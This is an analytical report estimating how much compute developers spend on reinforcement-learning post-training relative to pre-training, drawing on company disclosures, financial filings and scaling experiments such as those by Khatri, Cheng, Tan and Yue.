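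DeepSeek fine-tuned the pre-trained V3 on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning samples from its RL-trained model. If an example averages 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, the set has 6.4 billion tokens, and two passes through it take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of V3's pre-training compute. DeepSeek also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples, which outperformed the standard versions.

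A model can also learn from another model made by the same company. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, about 0.2% of its pre-training, but it included reasoning distilled from the R1 series. The 5,000 hours exclude whatever compute DeepSeek used to produce that reasoning.

The RL compute of a model trained on another model's traces is therefore a poor guide to how much the original developer used. Leaving out the teacher's RL makes the student look remarkably efficient, but adding the full amount to every student would count the same run many times. R1 is a better guide, provided that it was not itself trained on another model's traces. DeepSeek's researchers have stated that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

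### Larger shares since late 2025

Later open-weight models and products built on them point to larger RL stages. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the model's performance as comparable to GPT-5's and credits it partly to greater post-training compute. A blog post about the model, *DeepSeek V3.2*, puts RL post-training at more than 10% of pre-training compute and mentions 1,827 automatically generated task environments. If that pre-training compute was close to V3's, 10% would be about 270,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for R1. This growth, in less than a year, is substantial but much slower than OpenAI's tenfold increase between o1 and o3, which came out about four months apart.

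The highest shares come from Cursor, a company that makes programming software and trains its own coding models. For Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold on the same pre-trained model as before. Digital Applied reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. The later Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that a launch graphic attributed about 85% of total compute to Cursor's own further training and RL.

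If the remaining 15% was Moonshot's work, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot had used for the base model. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3. If Moonshot trained it on about as many tokens as V3, pre-training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Cursor used about 10²⁵. This estimate is very rough and doesn't show how much of Cursor's compute went to RL. Both Cursor percentages also come from secondary reports, so they deserve less weight than DeepSeek's table. But they make it plausible that by 2026 even a company without its own pre-trained model could use more compute for post-training than the original developer had used for pre-training.

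The table collects these disclosures. A dash marks an amount the source does not give. The shares are not fully comparable because some are of chip time and others of FLOP.

| Model | RL compute | Pre-training compute | RL as a share of pre-training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 10 times o1's | – | unknown | OpenAI |
| Grok 4 | about 10 times Grok 3's | – | about 100%, unit not stated | Ord; Palazzolo |
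| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours | 2,664,000 H800-hours | 3.8% | *DeepSeek-R1*; *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and data creation | 147,000 H800-hours | 2,664,000 H800-hours | 5.5% | *DeepSeek-R1*; *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 0.4% | Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | more than 4 × 10²³ FLOP, implied by the share | less than 0.01% | Epoch AI |
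| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | – | more than 10% | *DeepSeek V3.2* |
| Composer 1.5 | – | – | more than 100%, all post-training | Digital Applied |
| Composer 2.5 | – | – | about 570%, all of Cursor's training | Creeta |

Disclosed RL compute ranges from less than 0.01% to several hundred percent of pre-training compute, so analysts have no typical value to apply to a model whose developer has published nothing. Part of the spread comes from borrowed traces, and part comes from the base model, because the same RL run is a larger share of a smaller pre-training run.

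### Why companies publish so little

Ord points out that OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from its compute charts for o1, and Anthropic's Amodei declined to give an exact training cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither company gave a reason in those places, so most explanations for the omissions are inference.

The best-supported motive for secrecy concerns reasoning traces, not compute. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, xAI obscures some of Grok 3's reasoning tokens to guard against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the output. Epoch AI infers a similar motive for OpenAI, because DeepSeek showed that a limited number of traces can turn a pre-trained model into a competent reasoner.

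The motives for hiding the amount of RL compute are more speculative. Competitors would learn from a figure how much a given improvement costs and how much room for growth is left. In early 2025, they might also have learned how cheap the first reasoning models were to copy, since Amodei thought several companies could temporarily produce good ones. The reason may also be less strategic, since companies may have no agreed way to calculate a figure. Epoch AI finds it ambiguous whether training a model to imitate reasoning traces counts as "reasoning training", and a company would also have to decide whether to include failed runs and experiments.

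Companies tend to disclose what suits them. OpenAI and xAI announced large increases when they wanted to show that RL scales well, and Cursor emphasised its own share of the compute in a product built on another company's model. This pattern is also an inference, but it suggests that the published multiples may overstate typical growth, because a company that raised its RL compute only modestly had little reason to mention it. In 2026, xAI still described Grok 4.6's training in relative terms, saying it included a longer supplemental run than Grok 4.5's.

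## Outside estimates of total training and development compute

To convert the multiples that OpenAI and xAI published into amounts of compute, outsiders have to estimate how much the models used to begin with. Analysts have tried to do this using the chips a company rented, benchmark scores and, more recently, company accounts. Their estimates suggest that the compute used in the final training runs of leading models grew slowly after GPT-4. Companies used much more compute for the rest of development, and at OpenAI that amount kept growing fast.

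### Estimating a single run

Epoch AI estimated compute for open models from token counts or chip-hours, and the same methods work for closed models when enough is known about them. For GPT-4, it estimated training compute from the hardware and the length of the run. This requires assuming a utilisation rate, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

When it has neither kind of information, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then uses the curves to estimate how much compute would produce the unknown model's scores. Epoch tested the method by hiding the true compute of known models and trying to recover it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

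A more serious problem for anyone studying returns is that this method assumes a fixed relation between compute and capability, so it can't show that the relation has changed. If a developer finds a better algorithm, its model scores higher and the method overestimates the compute used. Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. Epoch also excludes reasoning models such as o1, because their extra inference compute raises their scores, so the method doesn't help with the models whose RL compute is in question.

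### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

For GPT-4.5, the two approaches give quite different answers. The scores point to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, partly on the basis of satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Middle values of 63,000 chips and 122 days come to about 185 million chip-hours. At an assumed utilisation of 30%:

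185 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 0.30 ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Even the lowest chip count combined with the shortest duration gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware evidence is more direct, so the score-based estimate is probably about three times too low. GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, and score-based estimates understate the compute of a model that performs poorly for its compute.

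Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 has a median near 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It allows for RL using 10% to 200% as much compute as pre-training. The range is wide because OpenAI has published nothing that would narrow it. To see how much the total depends on RL's share, suppose that pre-training took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which reproduces the median if RL used about half as much compute as pre-training. The last column of the table assumes H100 chips, with 30% utilisation in pre-training and 5% in RL.

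| RL as a share of pre-training | GPT-5's total FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 51 million |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 127 million |
| 100% | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 223 million |
| 200% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 414 million |

GPT-5 stays below the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 in every row when measured in FLOP, but in chip-hours it overtakes GPT-4.5's 185 million once RL exceeds about 80% of pre-training. The claim that GPT-5 used less training compute is therefore fairly well supported in FLOP, but much less so in chip time or money. It also depends on the size of the pre-training run, which is a guess.

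OpenAI had good reasons to choose a smaller run. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new reasoning techniques to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

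This doesn't explain why OpenAI did not apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says that rollouts and experiments take longer on a bigger model, and that good post-training data takes time to design and collect. OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming and customers had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

Chips were scarce as well. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and another such increase would have put GPT-5 at around 10²⁷ FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run needed at least 200,000. Scaling up from GPT-4's reported hardware gives a much higher estimate of roughly 800,000 H100s for about three months. OpenAI also needed its chips for experiments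 and serving users.

### Slow growth in recorded compute

GPT-5 fits the slow growth in recorded compute after GPT-4, when most record-setting models used less than three times GPT-4's total. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that three later models used 1.6 to 1.8 times as much: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10²⁵), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10²⁵) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵).

These estimates are uncertain. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from benchmark scores, and the method's average error is larger than the growth in question. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on comments from Anthropic that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which Epoch AI considers compatible with anything from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also counts o3 among the models below the threefold limit, but its list of large models gives no estimate for o3. Still, errors of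 this size can't hide growth near the fivefold yearly trend of the largest runs, which would have put leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP by the autumn of 2025.

This slow growth makes the returns to compute look much higher. GPT-5 scores about 24 points more than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If it used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compute grew 2.4-fold, or 1.25 doublings, and each doubling appears to have added 19 points. If compute had followed the fivefold trend over the 29 months between the two releases, it would have doubled more than five times, and each doubling would have added about 4 points.

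xAI's models broke from this pattern without changing the conclusion much. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4. Its summary of research findings puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, less than 10% more, although xAI's launch chart would imply a rise of about 80% if its bars measured operations. The two estimates may rest on different assumptions, but such a small rise fits better if the bars show chip time.

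### Compute outside the final run

OpenAI's 2024 accounts gave outsiders a first idea of how much R&D compute goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI used documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which put spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was "amortized over multiple years", meaning that the cost was spread over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute spending to $2 billion and total R&D compute spending to $5 billion.

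Final training runs of released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of this, at $370 million (185 million chip-hours at $2 each). If OpenAI spread the research cost over four years, R&D compute was $7 billion and the share falls to 7%. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

RL for the first reasoning models was a very small part of this total. Epoch AI assumed that the whole o-series took between 1% and 30% as much compute as its base models. Taking 30% of the upper estimate for GPT-4o gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $28 million at 30% utilisation and $170 million at 5%. Even $170 million is only about 3% of spending on R&D compute. If RL was a large input in 2024, most of it must have been in the experiments before the final runs, and the accounts don't separate those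 experiments by purpose.

### Two Chinese companies open their books

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, in case OpenAI was unusual. Both companies listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their spending. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared each sum with the cost of the models released over the same length of time starting one quarter later, since a company pays for a model before releasing it.

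They estimated that cost from the models' training compute:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

None of the inputs is known exactly, so Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and a range of FLOP for any model whose developer had disclosed too little. They then drew values from these ranges 50,000 times and calculated the total cost each time. Within a draw, all models shared the same price and the same utilisation for each kind of training. Separate draws for each model would have let high and low values cancel out, making the results look more precise than they are.

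Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the total still includes R&D compute spending on Hailuo.

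Z.ai's share has different weaknesses. Its reported spending covers fees to outside providers but omits the company's own hardware, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. Epoch AI lists $183 million of R&D compute for Z.ai in the first half of 2025. If that figure uses the same definition as the $216 million, Z.ai spent only $33 million in the previous half-year, and shifting the period by a quarter would also change the share a good deal.

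Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to devote a higher share of their spending to final training runs, since they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai does not clearly fit. Three companies are too few to confirm the pattern, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the majority of spending at any of them.

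### What an RL operation costs

The gap between FLOP and cost for RL depends on the assumed utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for RL in the main text of their article but give 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 10% and about 3%, compared with 23% for pre-training.

On the H800 chips in that calculation, 10²⁴ operations of pre-training take about 1.2 million chip-hours, which cost $2.5 million at $2 an hour. The same number of operations in RL takes 2.8 million chip-hours and costs $5.6 million at 10% utilisation, or 8.8 million chip-hours and $18 million at 3%. An RL stage that adds 10% to a model's FLOP could therefore add anywhere from 23% to over 70% to its cost. RL's share can be measured in either FLOP or cost, but it is meaningless if the numerator and denominator use different measures.

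The same problem affects estimates of the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a carefully prepared final run, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between jobs. If OpenAI's experiments reached half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 10% of the spending but 18% of the operations.

### Who pays for synthetic data?

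The accounting problem with borrowed reasoning traces also arises inside a single company, when a large model generates training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

Suppose the teacher uses 500 billion weights per token and generates 10 trillion tokens. At 2 operations per weight for each token, that takes 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a student with 100 billion weights on those tokens, at 6 operations per weight for each token, takes another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting only the student's training leaves out more than half of the combined 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training the teacher took another 10²⁶ FLOP, including all of it would multiply that total by about seven.

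Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that no larger or more expensive model was used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but developers rarely disclose this much. A company's total R&D compute largely avoids the problem because it includes the teacher model, the generated data and the student model once each. It omits the teacher only when the teacher belongs to another company.

### Growth in R&D compute since 2024

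An estimate of an input's growth can omit nine-tenths of the input and still be accurate if the omitted part grows at the same rate as the rest. At OpenAI, the two parts probably grew at different rates between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres into H100 equivalents, and finds 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. R&D took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and roughly half in 2025. Applying these shares to the year-end figures gives 290,000 and 870,000 H100 equivalents, so R&D compute tripled.

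Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a cross-check based on OpenAI's cloud bills of $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion. It gives 506,000 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million at the end of 2025. With the same shares, R&D compute rose only about 2.2-fold. Spending on R&D compute rose even less, from $5 billion to about $8 billion, because newer chips deliver more operations per dollar and much of the new capacity arrived late in the year.

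Compute for final training runs does not appear to have grown at even the lowest of these rates. GPT-4.5 took roughly 7% of OpenAI's R&D compute budget for 2024. If GPT-5 used half as much compute for RL as for pre-training, it would have cost about $250 million, or 3% of the 2025 budget. OpenAI trained other models in both years, and some of the 2025 experiments were for later releases. But counting only flagship training runs makes the input appear to fall during a period when the company's development effort at least doubled by most measures. Part of the apparent rise in returns therefore comes from leaving out the rest of development compute, whatever share of the extra compute went to RL.

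There is less data on training runs for 2026. In the middle of the year, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. Total spending is easier to track. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

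These totals include inference, which grew with the number of customers. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to divide the company's 2025 compute spending into $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. Published accounts of Anthropic's October 2026 public share-offering documents give no such split. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense covered the first half of 2026 and was up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, with revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million.

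Total operating expenses were therefore about $17 billion. R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D expense for the same period at $9.74 billion, which includes more than compute. R&D and compute together come to $18.7 billion, so at least $1.7 billion must have been counted in both. R&D compute in those six months was therefore between $1.7 billion and $8.9 billion, compared with an average of about $2 billion per half-year in 2025. A fall from that average is unlikely because the company's total compute spending had nearly quadrupled in a year, but these figures can't rule it out.

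## Controlled experiments: what more RL compute buys

Company accounts give a rough idea of how much R&D compute grew, but not of how much capability an extra unit of RL compute adds. Researchers can measure this on open models by fixing the starting model and the training tasks and varying only the length of the RL run. In such experiments, performance rises fairly predictably with compute. How far it can rise depends on the training recipe and the starting model, so analysts have no single rate of return to apply to OpenAI's or xAI's models.

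### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, using Nvidia's GB200 chips. In most of their experiments they trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that were correct, followed an S-shaped curve:

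pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute in GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B is the steepness. When B is higher, most of the gain comes within a narrower range of compute around the midpoint.

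The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero's, but it used newer chips and a much smaller model. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and estimated a ceiling of 0.645, a steepness of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. The second half of the run stayed close to the predicted curve.

These three numbers are enough to calculate the effect of doubling compute. At 5,000 hours, (10,909 / 5,000)^1.70 is about 3.77, so the model has made 1 / (1 + 3.77), or 21%, of its possible gain. At 10,000 hours, it has made 46%. The last column of the table assumes that the pass rate started at 0.30, which makes the possible gain 34.5 percentage points.

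| Doubling of RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of possible gain, before and after | Points added to the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 to 5,000 | 8% to 21% | 4.6 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 21% to 46% | 8.7 |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | 74% to 90% | 5.7 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 93% to 98% | 1.6 |

The last doubling takes ten times as many extra hours as the second and adds less than a fifth as much to the pass rate. Below the midpoint, though, each doubling adds more than the one before. A company on that part of the curve would get rising returns to RL compute even if its methods never changed. But we can infer little from this about very small RL runs, because Khatri and colleagues left out the first 1,500 hours, when the pass rate climbed quickly and did not yet follow the curve.

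The successful prediction is also a weaker test than it sounds. By 50,000 hours the curve was nearly flat, and the formula predicted a further rise of at most 3 points, whatever the starting pass rate, so a forecast of no change would have done almost as well. The choice of formula still matters, because a power law, the usual choice for pre-training, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the same data and at 0.74 when the fit began at 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times.

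### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer in more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The added precision reduces a mismatch between the program that generates the rollouts and the one that updates the weights, which calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The size of each update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so small mismatches can distort training.

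The loss function, which determines how strongly each token in a rollout changes the weights, also had a large effect. A popular version, DAPO, ignores some tokens once their probability has moved too far in one update. CISPO keeps these tokens but caps their influence. CISPO and a third version, GSPO, both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO.

Some changes raise the ceiling but slow the run down. Increasing the limit from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens per rollout raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two settings in a short experiment would pick the 14,000-token limit, which has the lower ceiling. Larger batches had a similar effect.

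Other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens and rollouts and how to normalise advantages, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Sending new weights to the rollout generators immediately, without waiting for a whole batch to finish, reduced idle time and made the run much more efficient, but affected the ceiling only slightly.

The two kinds of change are harder to separate once a recipe is good. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options and then reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Each time, the ceiling changed by no more than about 0.02, the margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model at this stage, although it still helped a larger one. The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore came from fixing a weak recipe, and other developers can't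 expect the same gain from the same fix.

### More compute or a better recipe?

In the formula, compute appears only in the ratio C_mid / C. A recipe that halves C_mid therefore has the same effect on the pass rate as doubling the compute, and someone who sees only the final score can't tell which happened. A score above the old ceiling would prove that the recipe, the model or the data had improved, but outsiders don't know where a company's old ceiling was.

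xAI said that it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 and also made training six times as compute-efficient. If the efficiency gain worked like a sixfold reduction in the midpoint, the two changes together were equivalent to a 60-fold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute would account for 56% of that increase and technique for 44%. An analyst who didn't know about the extra compute would credit the whole improvement to technique, while one who knew only about the compute would overestimate the effect of a tenfold increase.

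### Predicting beyond the training problems

Khatri and colleagues predicted performance on problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried to predict scores on public benchmarks, including some outside maths. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on 48,000 maths problems, and in a second run added 5,000 coding problems. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler, log-linear formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

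Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps well and were often almost indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off on several benchmarks, as the S-shaped curve had predicted, and the straight line's predictions were too high. Predictions were reliable for maths and for the average of five benchmarks, but much less so for coding and planning.

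Neither formula has been shown to hold far beyond the compute range it was fitted to. Khatri and colleagues' longest extrapolation was about threefold, for a larger model, and Cheng and colleagues' was twofold, while OpenAI's increase in compute from o1 to o3 was tenfold. Estimated ceilings are especially unreliable. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same scores give a ceiling of 48.5% if compute is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% if it is measured in training steps.

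The returns also depended on the mix of tasks. In straight-line fits, each doubling of compute added about 3.9 points on the 2024 AIME in the maths-only run and 6.6 in the mixed run. There was only one run of each kind, so some of the difference may be chance. But the result suggests that a modest amount of new task data can change how much the same compute raises scores, even on a maths test.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the straight-line pattern for a commercial model, which is evidence that the pattern isn't limited to small research models. Success on the training tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and accuracy also grew smoothly on tasks outside the training set. However, Meta reported only the number of steps, not the total compute, and the compute per step varies with rollout length. Meta also says that its new pre-training recipe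 needs less than a tenth of the compute of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, to reach the same capabilities. An improvement in technique can thus be as large as the increases in RL compute that companies have announced.

### Model size and repeated problems

The starting model affects the returns too. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models on maths problems, with sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They found that each doubling of compute removes a fixed proportion of the remaining errors:

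log(error rate) = −k × log(compute) + constant

If k were 0.1, a doubling would remove about 7% of the errors, reducing an error rate of 50% to about 47%. Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion weights. At small budgets the 32-billion-weight model beat the 72-billion-weight one because it could complete more training steps with the same compute. Tan and colleagues had no larger models to test, so it is uncertain whether the levelling off continues at the scale of leading commercial models.

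Their formula has no ceiling short of a perfect score, which seems to contradict Khatri and colleagues. Each formula fits its own data very well, and the two differ mainly at amounts of compute that the researchers did not reach. One possible reason for a ceiling is that the model runs out of useful problems. Khatri and colleagues' curve assumes a fixed set of training problems, and in their setup more compute means more passes through that set. If each step of the longest run used 128 problems with 16 attempts each, its 7,400 steps went through the set about 18 times. The hard problems came up more often than that, because the recipe drops any problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

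Tan and colleagues tested repetition directly by keeping total training constant while using fewer distinct problems. Repeating problems up to 25 times did no clear harm, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted, learning the training problems at the expense of new ones. This suggests that repetition alone did not cause the levelling off after 18 passes, though the two setups differ. It also means that a developer can increase RL compute for some time before needing new tasks, which are a separate cost.

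But reusing maths problems doesn't reliably improve performance in other fields. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, maths training improved scores on maths tests from primary-school problems to the AIME, but barely changed coding and science scores and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found more transfer, though it was uneven. Maths training raised Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench from 29.4% to 35.3%, but lowered its score on a test of correct tool use from 30.9% to 22.7%. More RL on maths alone is therefore unlikely to explain a broad rise in capability.

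### Pre-training makes RL more productive

Few researchers can afford to vary both pre-training and RL in large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues used small chess models instead. They pre-trained the models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and RL.

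The models that predicted human moves better after pre-training solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. Models that had seen more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns when they trained a language model with 1 billion weights on maths, starting RL from 14 points in its pre-training.

For a chess model with 20 million weights, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% of the total at small budgets to 32% at large ones. These are shares of FLOP, not chip time. If the same pattern holds for commercial models, a company that divided its compute well would increase RL faster than pre-training as its budget grew, and a count that left out RL would miss a growing part of the total. But these models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so the direction of the change is more likely to hold for commercial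 models than the percentages are.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a pre-trained model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that in current practice it doesn't. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The RL-trained models did better than the base models they came from with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

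To see how this can happen, suppose the base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 1%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the RL-trained model would solve only the first. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

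A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rarely solved problems. For 24 of 25 such problems on a primary-school maths test, the base model had produced at least one correct chain of thought. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing is a bigger concern on multiple-choice tests. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the Qwen base model solves 100% of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, within 1,024 attempts, which probably reflects guessing more than knowledge.

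Two smaller experiments support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 primary-school maths problems that a small model solved only after RL when it always chose its most probable next token. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 without RL. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to solve problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or both ways. RL helped the models that knew both methods choose the better one for each type of problem. Models that knew only one method stopped improving at about 50% or 60% accuracy on the longer problems, and RL did not lead them to discover the other method.

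### Where RL widened the range of solved problems

Some of the opposing evidence comes from longer training. Khatri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment called ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that sustained training modestly improved reasoning, although most of the total gain came from better formatting. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change their result.

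Cheng and colleagues found that gains from RL vary between benchmarks, even for the same trained model. The clearest gains came on BoxNet, a planning task in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after RL.

| Benchmark | Model and RL training | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | Qwen, maths | 3.8 to 9.9 | 34 to 51 |
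| BoxNet | Qwen, maths and code | 3.8 to 11.2 | 34 to 67 |
| BoxNet | Gemma, maths | 9.1 to 7.3 | 16 to 30 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen, maths | 15.7 to 33.5 | 90 to 83 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen, maths | 12.0 to 24.0 | 77 to 83 |

The AIME results at 1,024 attempts are weak evidence either way. Each contest has only 30 questions, and the result changed on two of them in each year. Three of those four changes depended on between one and three correct answers out of 1,024. BoxNet has 100 problems and shows larger changes. On one problem, Google's Gemma model failed all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Its true success rate beforehand was probably below 0.3%, so RL made success at least 250 times as likely.

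Even this doesn't prove that RL created a new method. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can help a model solve more problems within a given number of attempts just by making a rare existing strategy more common. Asking whether a method is new only makes sense with a limit on attempts, since random typing would eventually produce a correct answer. In practice, the dispute is about how rare a success must be to count as absent.

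Shen and colleagues' chess models show both effects. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Success within 16 attempts therefore hardly changed for the larger models. Meta saw success within 16 attempts rise during Muse Spark's training and took this as a sign that reasoning had stayed diverse. But 16 attempts are too few to reveal the narrowing that Yue and colleagues described. In Cheng and colleagues' AIME 2024 data, the RL-trained Qwen model is still ahead of its base model at 256 attempts and falls behind only at 1,024.

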